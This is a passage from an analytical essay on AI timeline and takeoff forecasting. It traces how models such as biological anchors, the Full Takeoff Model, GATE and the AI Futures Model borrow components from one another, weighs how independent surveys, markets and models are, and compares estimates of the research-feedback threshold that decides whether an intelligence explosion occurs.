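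The two models' probabilities for 2050 are 47% and 11%, so a method that looked for similar results would treat them as unrelated despite the borrowing. The borrowing probably did little harm, since *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* finds that Cotra's forecasts of spending and hardware prices were fairly close.

### The same evidence among the judgments

Epoch described its models as roughly "prior-forming" and its judgments as "posterior-forming", so it expected the judgments to build on the models. It never averaged the two groups. Averaging their dates, 2089 and 2045, would count some of the models twice.

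Cotra's personal forecast is the clearest case of overlap. According to Epoch, Cotra still derived it from the biological anchors model, with updated inputs and a lower bar for what counts as transformative. The eight staff members who weighted the forecasts tended to give more weight to Cotra's if they gave more to the model, with a correlation of about 0.6.

Karnofsky drew on several of the models. In *AI Timelines*, he lists biological anchors, semi-informative priors and a survey of AI researchers among the inputs to his forecast. Four of Epoch's ten forecasts, including Karnofsky's and Cotra's, came from people at Open Philanthropy.

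Samotsvety's dependence on other models is harder to trace. Epoch attributed the team's earlier dates largely to a shift from outside-view to inside-view models. Samotsvety said its members had come to rely on "more direct considerations", such as how AI might progress year by year and the chance of a war over Taiwan. That doesn't show that they adopted biological anchors, but some members still gave substantial weight to semi-informative priors, so this model also affects the judgment with the highest weight.

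Removing Cotra and Karnofsky raises the judgments' average for 2050 only slightly, from 57% to 59%. The double counting matters more for how much confidence to place in the loose agreement among five forecasts between 40% and 63%. Two of them rest partly on the same model, and the others come from people who had access to the same published work.

The consensus also depended on which forecasts Epoch included. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* reports that in an October 2022 tournament, superforecasters, people with excellent records on mostly geopolitical questions, gave AGI about a 21% chance by 2050. With equal weights, adding their forecast as a sixth judgment would have lowered the log-odds pool from 53% to 47%.

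Epoch acknowledged most of the weaknesses. It asked readers not to take the weights too literally and noted that they didn't necessarily reflect what its staff believed about timelines. Only 17% of the researchers invited to the AI Impacts survey responded, and nobody knew how accurate Metaculus was on long-range AI questions. The forecasts also concerned different events. Samotsvety predicted when an AI could pass a demanding version of the Turing test, in which judges try hard to tell it from a person, while Davidson's forecast was for AGI that could do virtually any cognitive task at no more than human cost. Epoch left out forecasts with too little explanation, such as Daniel Kokotajlo's.

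### The weights in late 2026

Kokotajlo is now one of the forecasters in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026). They all expect a *Superhuman AI Researcher*, an AI that makes human researchers unnecessary to AI research, to arrive in 2027 unless people deliberately slow development. A copy of the Metaculus question saved by Longterm Wiki in March 2026 shows an estimate of September 2032, seven years earlier than in Epoch's table. *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* (Lee, 2026) reports that a panel of experts and superforecasters surveyed in spring 2026 gave a later median of 2050 for AGI. The panel's definition requires AI to beat top experts at 90% of non-physical tasks for no more than five times the human cost.

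Recent progress gives some support to the view that Epoch should have trusted the inside-view models more. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, found that superforecasters had underestimated the previous 18 months of progress by more than AI experts had. But a forecast for 2027 is still a forecast, and the earlier dates that Metaculus and the AI Futures Project now give are partly responses to the same news.

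Even an arrival by 2030 would be surprisingly weak evidence about how to weight the models. Biological anchors gave it a probability of 8%, and semi-informative priors gave it 6%. Multiplying each model's weight by the probability it gave to the event, then rescaling, would raise the weight on biological anchors from 0.50 to about 0.63 and leave the weight on semi-informative priors almost unchanged, at 0.27. The pooled judgments would have done better than the pooled models, because they gave 25% by 2030 and the models gave only 8%. None of the five models gave the event more than 8%, so no choice of weights could have raised their average above that.

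## Compute-based models from biological anchors to the AI Futures Model

Biological anchors, which got half the weight among Epoch's five models, has several well-known descendants. They all estimate how much an AI's abilities depend on computation, then forecast when a developer will have enough of it. Forecasters have changed where the estimate comes from and what happens on the way there, but each new model has kept parts of an older one. The AI Futures Model has two lines of ancestors, so it appears twice in this family tree:

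```
Brain-speed comparison (Moravec, 1988)
└─ Biological anchors (Cotra, 2020)
   └─ Full Takeoff Model (Davidson, 2023)
      ├─ GATE (Epoch AI, 2025)
      └─ AI Futures Model (December 2025)

METR's time-horizon trend (March 2025)
└─ AI 2027 timelines model (April 2025)
   └─ AI Futures Model (December 2025)
```

### From running a brain to training one

The roboticist Hans Moravec estimated how many operations per second a human brain performs and asked when computers would match it. According to *AI Futures Model* (2025), which introduced the newest model in the tree, Moravec predicted in 1988 that supercomputers would reach human-level AI by 2010 and personal computers by 2030, then in 1999 changed the date to 2040. Ray Kurzweil and Shane Legg made similar comparisons around 2000 and got dates in the late 2020s.

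The post says this kind of forecasting has a "surprisingly good track record". That seems generous to Moravec, whose first predicted date has passed and whose second is thirty years later. A fair score would also have to include any forgotten forecasters who used the method.

A computer as fast as a brain still needs training. Cotra kept the brain as a reference point but estimated the computation needed to train a system like it. That amount depends heavily on how long the system must think about each example it learns from. Increasing this time from ten seconds to a month multiplies the training compute by about 100,000, so Cotra used a very wide probability distribution.

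Cotra also added algorithmic progress, which introduced effective compute to this family of models. The model assumed that hardware prices and algorithms would improve along steady trends, regardless of research spending or AI assistance. The median date was about 2050.

### Adding research and automation

Davidson (2023), in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, kept Cotra's distribution for the training requirement and replaced the steady trends. In the Full Takeoff Model, the effective compute of the largest training run is

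software efficiency × operations per dollar × dollars spent

The three growth rates therefore add up. Research spending raises software efficiency and operations per dollar according to a *semi-endogenous growth model*, a standard economic model in which research produces progress but each further gain takes more research than the last. Davidson's fit to past data implied that each doubling of cumulative spending on software research produces 1.25 doublings of software efficiency. If cumulative spending grows by 25% a year, efficiency grows by about 31%. For hardware, each doubling of research spending produced about five doublings of operations per dollar.

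The other big change was to model AI helping with research before it can do all of it. Davidson had to estimate how much more compute it takes to train an AI that can do every cognitive task than one that can do 20% of them, weighted by economic value. His best guess for this "effective FLOP gap" (a FLOP is one arithmetic operation) was a factor of 10,000. In the central scenario, training with 2020 algorithms takes 10³² FLOP for 20% of tasks and 10³⁶ for all of them.

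The evidence for that gap is thin. The improvement from the language model GPT-2 to its successor, GPT-3, took about 300 times as much compute. Davidson guessed that two more jumps of that size might cross the gap, which suggests a factor of about 100,000. Extrapolating the relation between brain size and IQ suggests a factor of about 100, but ignores the possibility that AI will be much better at some tasks than at others. Davidson considered any factor between 10 and 100 million plausible.

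Once AI has taken over a share x of the tasks, people can concentrate on the rest, and output rises by a factor of at least 1/(1 − x). It can rise further if AIs far outnumber the people who used to do the automated tasks. With Davidson's best guess for how much the remaining tasks limit output, the maximum factor is 1/(1 − x)³, so automating half the tasks multiplies output by between two and eight. Thomas Kwa later used the lower bound as the formula for the research speedup in METR's simplified model.

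In the central scenario, automation shortens the time to cross the gap from about 12 years to about 5. When Davidson ran the model many times with randomly drawn parameter values, the median time was 3 years.

With those draws, the median date for AGI was 2043, compared with 2053 for biological anchors, according to Davidson. The two models use the same distribution for the training requirement, so the comparison provides no new evidence about that requirement. The ten-year difference comes entirely from the parts that Davidson changed: higher spending, help from AI, and the option of using huge amounts of compute to run trained AI systems.

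### Putting the gap into a whole economy

Epoch AI took over the gap in *GATE* (2025), which describes a model of investment, automation and economic growth. Let C be the effective compute behind the best AI, T the amount needed to automate every task, Δ the gap in powers of ten, and f₀ the share of tasks automated at the start. Between the two ends of the gap, the automated share is

f = f₀ + (1 − f₀) × (log₁₀C − log₁₀T + Δ)/Δ

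Using Davidson's values of 10³⁶ for T and 4 for Δ, and setting f₀ to zero for simplicity, 10³⁴ operations automate half the tasks and 10³⁵ automate three-quarters. Each tenfold increase in compute automates another quarter of the tasks.

The research law is also of the same type as Davidson's. If S is software efficiency and I is annual research spending, then

growth rate of S = θ × S^(−φ) × I^λ

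θ sets the overall pace, φ how much harder progress gets as software improves, and λ how much extra spending helps. If spending grows at a constant rate g, software efficiency eventually grows at λg/φ, so the ratio λ/φ does the same job as Davidson's 1.25. Whether a ratio of this kind is high enough for AI research to keep accelerating is a matter for takeoff models. GATE adds a ceiling, so that growth slows as software and hardware approach the best that is physically or mathematically possible.

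The Full Takeoff Model and GATE differ in an important way in how automation speeds up research. In the Full Takeoff Model, AIs do research tasks directly. In GATE, research depends on money, so automation speeds it up by making the economy richer and further investment more worthwhile. The AI Futures Project's post describes both models as dividing research into tasks for AI to take over, which fits the Full Takeoff Model better.

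According to the same post, GATE gives 2034 with its median parameters. In the basic version, an imaginary planner who foresees the consequences chooses every investment to make people as well off as possible over time. Real companies and governments don't invest like that, and GATE has optional settings for uncertainty and for underinvestment in research. A date from the basic version therefore depends on unusually good decisions, which is easy to forget when it is listed with the others.

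### Replacing the brain with a benchmark

In April 2025, a group of forecasters published AI 2027, a detailed scenario of rapid AI progress. Lifland and Jurkovic (2025) built its timelines model with forecasters from the company FutureSearch and described it in *Timelines Forecast*. Unlike the biological anchors model, it does not use comparisons with the human brain. It forecasts when AI companies will develop a *superhuman coder*, an AI that can do any coding task the best engineer at a leading AI company can do, 30 times as fast and cheaply enough to run 30 copies for every human engineer.

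One of its two methods extends METR's time-horizon trend. In March 2025, the best public AI had an 80% success rate on tasks that take people 15 minutes. The forecasters estimated that this task length was doubling every 4.5 months, and they allowed for the possibility that each doubling would take 10% less time than the last. Jurkovic's median estimate of the time horizon a superhuman coder would need was 1.5 months of human work, while Lifland's was 10 years.

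A simple calculation shows how much these choices matter. It leaves out the extra time needed to make the AI fast and cheap, and any help AI gives with research.

| Required horizon | Doublings needed | Constant doubling time | Each doubling 10% faster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 months | 10 | December 2028 | August 2027 |
| 10 years | 16.3 | April 2031 | April 2028 |

If every doubling is 10% faster than the one before, even an infinite number of doublings takes only 45 months. The horizon becomes infinite in December 2028, so any horizon requirement is met by then. The shape of the curve can therefore matter more than the estimate of what a superhuman coder needs, although the estimate looks like the harder question.

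The first method gave both forecasters a median of 2027. The second starts from a benchmark of AI research tasks and adds the time needed to close several gaps between that benchmark and real work. It gave medians of 2028 for Lifland, 2027 for Jurkovic, and 2032 for the FutureSearch forecasters, who made their own guesses for the same list of gaps. The two methods aren't independent, because both use METR's doubling time.

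The model's April version assumed that if AI doubled the output of software research, software would keep improving twice as fast indefinitely, with no allowance for ideas becoming harder to find. After criticism from a reader, Lifland replaced this in May with an assumption borrowed from Davidson's model, that each doubling of total research effort brings the same amount of progress. This change alone moved the time-horizon method's median 13 months later. With some smaller changes, the two methods then gave medians of February 2029 and March 2030.

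This correction made two models more alike by removing a mistake from one of them, so a weighting scheme based on shared parts would have lowered both models' weights. Another mistake did not affect other models because none of them had copied it. The code overestimated how much AI would speed up research at intermediate points, using a factor of 3.06 at one halfway point where the formula should have given 1.87. This made the resulting date about nine months too early.

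### Combining the two lines

The AI Futures Model still derives the requirement from METR's trend but ties the trend to effective compute instead of calendar time. If compute grows more slowly, so does the time horizon. The model then uses the same formulas for three stages, in which AI automates coding, then matches the best human researchers' "research taste" (skill at choosing and learning from experiments), and then improves itself without needing human researchers.

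With Lifland's median parameters, it puts the superhuman coder in December 2031. The old time-horizon model, with median parameters and accelerating growth, had given January 2027. The post explains the five years roughly as follows:

| Change | Delay |
|---|---|
| Less help from AI before it can do all the coding | 2 years |
| Updated parameters, mostly for time horizons | 1 year |
| Slower forecast growth of compute and research staff | 1 year |
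| Counting the compute needed for experiments | 1 year |

The builders say that improving the model changed their views more than new evidence did. This is a useful measure of structural uncertainty, because much of a five-year change came from the same people rethinking their equations. Lifland then put the overall forecast about a year and a half later than the model's median, mainly to allow for undiscovered mistakes and possible shortages of training data.

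### The parts side by side

The table lists where each model's main components came from. For AI 2027 it describes the time-horizon method as first published.

| Model | Compute requirement | Effective compute | Law of research progress | Task automation | Compute trends | METR horizons |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moravec | Brain's speed | No | None | None | Computer speeds | No |
| Biological anchors | Training a brain-like system | Yes | None, steady trends | None | Cotra's projections | No |
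| Full Takeoff Model | Cotra's distribution | Yes | Semi-endogenous | Gap from 20% to 100% of tasks | Cotra's software rate, Davidson's fits for the rest | No |
| GATE | Cotra's method | Yes | Semi-endogenous, with ceilings | Davidson's gap, in the economy | Epoch's estimates | No |
| AI 2027 | Horizon for a superhuman coder | Only implicitly | No diminishing returns | Growing research speedup | Slowdown from 2029 | Yes |
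| AI Futures Model | Horizon for full coding automation | Yes | Diminishing returns | Coding, then research taste | Projection for the leading company | Yes |

This can be turned into a rough similarity score. The example below uses four models, leaving out Moravec's comparison, which is too simple, and the AI 2027 model, which its builders have replaced. Each pair of models gets 1 point for each component that is the same, half a point for each that is similar, and nothing otherwise. The METR column doesn't count, because only one of the four models uses time horizons. Dividing the total by five gives a score between 0 and 1.

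The Full Takeoff Model and GATE, for instance, get a full point each for effective compute and the research law, and half a point each for the requirement and automation, for a total of 3 out of 5, or 0.6. These scores are illustrative, and someone else could reasonably choose different ones.

| | Biological anchors | Full Takeoff Model | GATE | AI Futures Model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological anchors | 1 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
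| Full Takeoff Model | 0.5 | 1 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| GATE | 0.3 | 0.6 | 1 | 0.3 |
| AI Futures Model | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 1 |
| **Row total** | 2.0 | 2.5 | 2.2 | 1.9 |
| **Weight (1/total)** | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.53 |
| **Share of all weight** | 27% | 21% | 24% | 28% |

The weights are the climate scientists' independence weights, each equal to one divided by its row total. They add up to about 1.9, so by this measure the four models count as about two independent ones.

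The shares, however, are close to the 25% that each model would get in a simple average. The models' dates of 2050, 2040, 2034 and 2032 refer to different events, but if they all referred to the same one, both the simple and the weighted mean would be 2039. Independence weights change an average when some models are near-copies of each other and others are more independent. Here the borrowing is spread fairly evenly across the models, so the weights barely affect the average. The main lesson is that the shared assumptions make the average less reliable.

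Scoring the components equally is also questionable. The training requirement probably affects the date more than any other component of the older models, and it is exactly the same in biological anchors and the Full Takeoff Model. Weighting components by how much they affect the date would put those two models closer together.

### What the scores leave out

Some of the same people built or commented on several of these models, which a component table can't show. Davidson thanks Cotra, Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland for feedback on the Full Takeoff Model, and Kokotajlo and Lifland later helped build the AI Futures Model. Jaime Sevilla and Edu Roldán of Epoch coded Davidson's model, and Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu commented on it. All four are among GATE's nine authors. Davidson also credits Carl Shulman with introducing many of the core ideas.

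People who review one another's work catch mistakes, but they are also likely to find the same arguments convincing and overlook the same things. In all the models, more compute and better algorithms steadily produce progress. Davidson lists this among the framework's assumptions, along with leaving out data as a separate input. The GATE paper also leaves it out, and Lifland names data as a reason to expect later dates than the AI Futures Model gives.

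Adding 0.2 to every pair's score for shared readers and reviewers would lower the total weight from 1.9 to about 1.5 but hardly change the shares. Nobody knows whether 0.2 is a sensible figure. Finding out would take a study like Boé's, which tested whether climate models that share a component produce more similar results.

### An assumption that was too slow

The older models in this family shared one error. Cotra assumed that the algorithms relevant to AGI would double in efficiency only every 2.5 years. Davidson kept that figure and called it conservative, although most measurements in particular areas suggested a doubling every one to two years. Davidson noted that a faster rate would bring AGI two to five years closer.

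The later studies that GATE draws on found even faster progress, with the compute needed for a given result halving every 9 to 16 months. Over ten years, efficiency grows by a factor of 16 if it doubles every 2.5 years, about 180 if it doubles every 16 months, and about 10,000 if it doubles every 9 months.

Physical compute also grew faster than it did in the Full Takeoff Model. Sarma and colleagues report that the training compute of leading models has grown four- to sixfold a year since 2010. Together with the algorithmic gains, this means effective compute grows roughly 7- to 15-fold a year, compared with about 2.5-fold under the original settings of Davidson's model.

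The largest training run Davidson mentions is 3 × 10²⁴ operations, and the median requirement is 10³⁶. Closing that gap takes 29 years at 2.5-fold growth a year, but 10 to 14 years at the measured rates. This calculation ignores limits on spending and help from AI, but it explains why the model's date was so sensitive to trends that anyone could check.

The Full Takeoff Model gave 2040 with Davidson's preferred settings. According to the AI Futures Project's post, updating the model for faster progress moves the median to the late 2020s or early 2030s, and Sarma and colleagues cite an update that gives about 2030. In that update, faster growth rates alone moved the date from 2040 to late 2034. The rest of the change came from cutting the training requirement from 10³⁶ to 2 × 10³² operations, on the grounds that AI systems of late 2024 could already automate perhaps 2.5% of AI research tasks.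 That percentage is a guess, and the update gives a range of 1 to 10%.

The measured growth rates show that biological anchors and the Full Takeoff Model shared an error in their inputs. It is still unknown whether their dates were also too late. The ten-year gap between their medians, 2053 and 2043, did not reflect this error because both models assumed the same slow algorithmic progress, though someone comparing them in 2023 might have taken the gap as a guide to the uncertainty.

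The newer AI 2027 and AI Futures models don't have this error, but they share a different weakness, which is their dependence on METR's time horizons. Kokotajlo calls these the best single source of evidence but is nervous about relying on them so much. The people timed on the longer tasks seem to have been more skilled than those timed on the shorter ones, and the tests become far more expensive as tasks get longer. Kokotajlo also calculated that replacing accelerating growth with a constant doubling time would alone delay full coding automation by five years, to 2034. If the time horizon turns out to be a poor guide to real research work, both models will be wrong for the same reason, and so will any later model that copies the method.

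### Are surveys, markets and models independent?

Beyond this family of models, Sarma and colleagues have a fair case that a shift across "independent methods" strengthens the evidence, even though surveys, prediction markets and compute-based models all respond to some of the same news.

The methods do differ in kind and in their known faults. A survey collects opinions from many researchers, who may have spent only minutes on each question. A prediction market or forecasting platform rewards people for being right and lets them update their forecasts whenever they like. A compute-based model calculates a date from measured quantities. Surveys are sensitive to wording, platforms need narrow questions that somebody can settle, and models depend on estimates of brain compute that vary by orders of magnitude.

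The change in a forecast over time is also more trustworthy than the forecast date itself. If a survey's wording always makes people answer ten years too late, the bias affects the old and new answers equally and doesn't alter the difference between them. Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys of AI researchers, the median date for machines that outperform people at every task moved from 2060 to 2047, and the date for full automation of labour moved 48 years earlier. The Metaculus forecast moved from about 2070 in 2020 to about 2033 in early 2026. The methods still disagree by more than a decade, which suggests that people using one aren't just copying another.

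Subtraction doesn't remove a shared overreaction to news, though. Suppose each method's forecast is twice as likely to shift towards earlier dates if AGI is close as if it isn't. Three independent shifts would then raise the probability of AGI being close from 50% to 89%. If all three were reactions to one impressive product, they would count as a single shift and raise it only to 67%. The RAND review doesn't estimate how much the shifts overlap.

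Its own evidence suggests that they overlap a good deal. Sarma and colleagues write that models such as Cotra's and Davidson's "are shaping expectations about AI timelines across research, industry, and government", and those groups include the people who answer surveys and trade on forecasts. Surveys and forecasts also influence the models. The AI Futures Project's post discusses the researcher survey, combined forecasts from Metaculus and another platform, and the dates given by AI companies before presenting its own model. The post also adjusts that model's output by judgment.

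The review is more careful about investment, warning that the companies investing most in AI also make some of the boldest forecasts, so their spending and predictions may reinforce each other rather than provide independent confirmation. The same caution applies to surveys, markets and models. Elsewhere the review supports its conclusion with what it calls an "independent European policy assessment", but RAND itself published that assessment, which looked at the same evidence.

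The model-builders' forecasts haven't always followed the general trend. In December 2025, the AI Futures Model gave dates several years later than the AI 2027 model had, because its builders had found problems in their earlier work. They moved their forecasts earlier again during 2026. A method that can produce forecasts against the general trend for independent reasons is more useful as a check, even if it makes the overall shift look less consistent.

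The most independent part of the shift probably comes from updating the older models with measured growth in compute and algorithms. Moving the Full Takeoff Model's forecast from 2040 to 2034 required no new opinion about AGI. Moving it further, to about 2030, required a judgment about how useful current AI is for research, which is less independent because survey respondents and Metaculus forecasters were judging the same systems.

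Sarma and colleagues also say that current forecasting uses a narrow set of methods and disciplines, and recommend bringing in econometricians, cognitive scientists and historians of technology. Forecasters from those fields would still read about the same AI releases, but would be less likely to start from Cotra's distribution or Davidson's gap.

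## Takeoff and growth models that fall on either side of a threshold

The compute-based models differ mainly in the dates they forecast, and a date halfway between two forecasts is a possible outcome. Models of takeoff and economic growth can differ on whether progress will keep speeding up or fade. Averaging a model in which progress keeps speeding up with one in which it fades gives steady growth, which neither model predicts.

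### The feedback condition

Many takeoff models use the same kind of research equation as GATE, with labour in place of spending. Let A be the level of AI software, measured by how much work it gets out of a given amount of hardware, and let L be the research labour that goes into improving it. Then

growth rate of A = δ × L^λ × A^(−β)

Here δ scales the rate of progress, β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find, and λ accounts for researchers duplicating one another's work. If λ is 0.7, doubling the number of researchers makes progress only 1.6 times as fast. If the number of researchers stays constant, the growth rate falls as A rises.

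Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, shows how this changes when AI does all the research. With a fixed stock of hardware C, software that is twice as efficient can run twice as many AI researchers, so L = C × A. Substituting this into the equation gives

growth rate of A = δ × C^λ × A^(λ − β)

Each improvement makes the next one come faster if λ is larger than β, and slower if λ is smaller. Forecasters usually state this condition as a ratio, r = λ/β, with the threshold at 1. Davidson's figure of 1.25 for software in the Full Takeoff Model estimates this ratio. Ord uses r for 1 + λ − β, which has the same threshold but different values, so two papers that both give r as 1.2 may not agree.

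Suppose two models both have β = 0.5, but one has λ = 0.3 and the other has λ = 0.7. Their values of r are 0.6 and 1.4, which average to 1. Suppose also that the first doubling of the software level takes a year in both models. Each later doubling takes 15% longer than the one before if r is 0.6, and 13% less time if r is 1.4.

| | r = 0.6 | r = 1 (the average) | r = 1.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time for the tenth doubling | 3.5 years | 1 year | 3.4 months |
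| Software level after 7 years | 35 times | 128 times | about 140,000 times |
| Long run | Growth keeps slowing | Steady exponential growth | Infinite after 7.7 years |

In the averaged model, software doubles every year indefinitely. Growth slows from the start in one of the original models and runs away within eight years in the other.

The infinity is a feature of the equation, and Ord isn't sure that anyone in the field expects it to happen. People who use these models expect the curve to fit for a while, perhaps across many orders of magnitude, before some limit stops the growth.

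The threshold also matters less for models that lie close to it. With β still at 0.5, ten doublings take about 10.2 years if r is 0.99 and 9.0 years if r is 1.07. Averaging these two models would distort a ten-year forecast only slightly, even though they are on opposite sides of the threshold. The average becomes misleading when the models are far apart or the forecast extends far into the future.

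### Estimates of r

History gives a way to estimate r from two growth rates. While people did nearly all AI research, software improved at a fairly steady rate, so growth in research effort must have roughly cancelled the growing difficulty of finding ideas. In symbols, λ times the growth rate of research effort equals β times the growth rate of software. Therefore

r = growth rate of software / growth rate of research effort

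*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) assumes that software efficiency and research effort have both tripled each year, which makes r equal to 1. But it also lists estimates of yearly software progress ranging from 1.5-fold, for small training runs, to 10-fold, for everything that goes into a model. If research effort triples each year, those two figures give r as 0.4 and 2.1, so the choice of measure alone can put r on either side of the threshold.

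Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, concludes that software is probably improving faster than research effort is growing, which puts r above 1. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) reports that piece's range for r as 1 to 4 and lists estimates by three other groups: Tom Davidson and Thomas Houlden, Ege Erdil and colleagues, and Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill.

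| Data | Researchers | Central estimate of r | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer chess | Erdil and colleagues | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| Computer vision | Davidson and Houlden | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Computer vision | Ho and Whitfill | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Language models | Ho and Whitfill | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |

Tadepalli's own estimate is 1.07, with a 95% interval from 0.45 to 2.52. The numerator is mainly the fall in the cost of running a model that reaches a fixed score on a test of graduate-level science, combined with three estimates based on training costs. The denominator is the growth in staff at leading AI companies, about 2.4-fold a year.

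Most of the central estimates are above 1, but nearly all the ranges extend below it. The estimates also share authors and data. Davidson helped to write two of them, and Ho worked on the chess estimate and the two with Whitfill, who is also one of Cunningham's co-authors. Cunningham et al. and Tadepalli both use the same 2024 estimate of progress in language models and rely partly on Epoch AI's figures for staff growth, so it isn't surprising that both get an r of about 1.

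Tadepalli objects to treating research labour as a single quantity. In the standard equation, enough weak researchers can replace any strong one, so some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli's model instead divides research into tasks that all have to get done. In this model, software progress lets AI do more of the tasks and do each one with less compute.

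An explosion requires AI both to get cheaper to run and to learn new tasks. If it only gets cheaper, the tasks that still need people limit progress. If it only learns new tasks, the same hardware has to cover more work and the supply of AI labour doesn't grow. Each effect has its own version of r, and the lower one determines whether an explosion happens.

For cost, r is 1.07, as given above. To estimate r for the share of tasks, Tadepalli combines METR's time horizons with the lengths of the tasks METR uses to measure them. Each doubling of the horizon automates about 60% of the work that still needs people, which gives an r of 3.45. When Tadepalli drew the inputs at random from their plausible ranges, r was above 1 for cost in 56% of draws, for tasks in 85%, and for both in 49%.

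The median of the lower value was 0.99. As a forecast, this implies almost perfectly steady growth, but the 95% interval runs from 0.44 to 2.21, so a single model can have the same problem as an average of two. Tadepalli warns that the 49% isn't the probability of an explosion, because the ranges only reflect the published evidence. More usefully, the rate at which AI gets cheaper to run accounts for 45% of the uncertainty. None of the draws in the fifth with the slowest progress on cost produced an explosion, while 85% of those in the fastest fifth did.

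Cunningham and colleagues instead ask whether the feedback is strong enough now, while people still do much of the work. They measure AI with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. With r at 1, progress sustains its own acceleration only if each extra point on the index raises research productivity by at least 15%. Anthropic's staff reported that using Claude made them four times as productive, after models had gained 16 points since early 2025. That is about 9% per point, and Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is too high. They also think the feedback is getting stronger, and they wrote before METR measured the acceleration at Anthropic.

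This doesn't contradict the Forethought piece, which assumes research is already fully automated. The feedback could be below the threshold today and above it later, so averaging the two results would combine estimates for different stages of automation.

### Compute as a bottleneck

All these estimates could be too optimistic if AI researchers run short of compute for experiments. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to experiments and only 10% to final training runs. If every new idea needs a large experiment, a million extra AI researchers would spend most of their time waiting for compute.

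Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu estimated how easily research labour can substitute for experimental compute, and their results range from not at all to quite easily. Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, call the findings inconclusive. Tadepalli's model leaves out experimental compute, so its 49% figure applies only if experiments aren't the bottleneck.

Training compute may be a bottleneck too. Hans Gundlach and colleagues retrained older AI designs with and without particular innovations to find the sources of efficiency gains from 2012 to 2023. They accounted for a gain of nearly 7,000 times, but most of it depended on training at ever larger scale. Without the scale-dependent changes, efficiency rose only about 2.6 times. Dividing the growth rate this implies by Tadepalli's figure for staff growth gives an r of about 0.1, far below the threshold.

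That may be too pessimistic. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that researchers may have found improvements that work at large scale because growing compute made those the ones worth finding. With fixed compute, they might have found others. We can't settle this with historical data, because leading AI companies have never stopped adding compute for long.

Over a longer period, compute wouldn't stay fixed. Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* describes two further feedback loops, in which AI designs better chips and helps to build more of them. It gives the software loop about a 50% chance of sustaining acceleration by itself, chip technology 65% and chip production 80%. If these were independent, the chance that at least one loop would sustain acceleration would be 96.5%. But they aren't independent, because if ideas turn out to be harder to find than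 expected, more than one loop would be weaker. The chance could therefore be as low as 80%, and all these figures rest on judgments from a single piece of work.

### Weak links in the economy

Growth models also have a threshold, which depends on how well tasks can replace one another. Economists measure this with the *elasticity of substitution*, σ. When σ is above 1, plenty of one task can make up for a shortage of another, but when it is below 1, every task is essential.

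Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, call the essential tasks "weak links" and use a σ of 0.3. To see how much this matters, suppose machines suddenly do some tasks in unlimited quantity at no cost, and those tasks used to account for a share s of all spending. Output is then multiplied by

(1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1 − σ))

| Tasks automated without limit | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.75 |
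|---|---|---|---|
| Software, 2% of spending | 1.01 | 1.02 | 1.06 |
| Half of all paid work, a third of spending | 1.19 | 1.5 | 3.4 |
| 95% of spending | 3.6 | 20 | 8,000 |

If σ is 1 or more, every entry in the table is infinite. Jones and Tonetti use the first two rows to represent automated software and automated cognitive work. At their value of σ, perfect and free automation of a third of the economy raises output by less than a fifth, because the other two-thirds limits output.

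Acemoglu's small estimate comes from multiplying task exposure by cost savings. If AI cuts costs by a fifth on tasks that make up 5% of the economy, productivity rises by about 1%. The calculation includes no feedback into research. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* attributes the gap between low estimates of this kind and high ones mainly to the fact that the low ones consider only what recent AI models can do, whereas the high ones assume AGI.

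Jones and Tonetti report that Acemoglu's result amounts to less than 0.1 percentage points of extra productivity growth a year. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel questioned some of the inputs and got 0.7 percentage points. Averaging the two estimates is reasonable because they differ over the size of the same kind of effect, but it would not be reasonable to include a model with explosive growth, which predicts a different kind of effect.

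Jones and Tonetti do include feedback. Automation raises output, some of the output pays for research, and research leads to more automation. They calibrate their model on historical data and find that machines have improved at least 3 percentage points a year faster than people at the tasks each does. If no further tasks had been automated after 1950, American businesses would have lost 87% of their productivity growth. The weak point is that they used ChatGPT to estimate which tasks had been automated in each period. If the true rate of automation was half their estimate, the advantage of machines in the business sector might be as small as 0.1 percentage points a year.

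In Jones and Tonetti's model, growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075 if AI continues the historical pattern. If the whole economy automates as fast as the computer industry did, income becomes infinite, but not until about 2060. If people will always have to do some of the tasks, growth eventually falls to the rate at which they get better at them, but if machines can do everything, growth explodes. Jones and Tonetti run both cases, and one in between, because historical data can't show which is right.

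*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026), a working paper from the National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), reaches a much faster result by combining feedback between research fields with feedback through the economy, in which higher output pays for more research. Growth explodes if the combined feedback outweighs the growing difficulty of finding ideas, even if no single loop is strong enough to do so alone. For example, loops with strengths of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.2 add up to 1.1, above the threshold. In a simple simulation, full automation of software research and 5% automation elsewhere lead to infinite growth within six years.

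The two papers disagree less about mechanisms than their results suggest. Davidson and colleagues find that bottlenecks don't prevent an explosion if automation spreads through the tasks fast enough. Jones and Tonetti's model also produces an explosion once machines do every task. In their model, the growth rate of ideas is proportional to research spending divided by the cube of the stock of ideas, and machine productivity rises with the 4.13th power of that stock. With full automation, research spending rises at least as fast as machine productivity, so the exponent on ideas in the growth rate is at least 4.13 − 3, or 1.13. This is above zero, the threshold for an explosion, even in the version based on ordinary business history.

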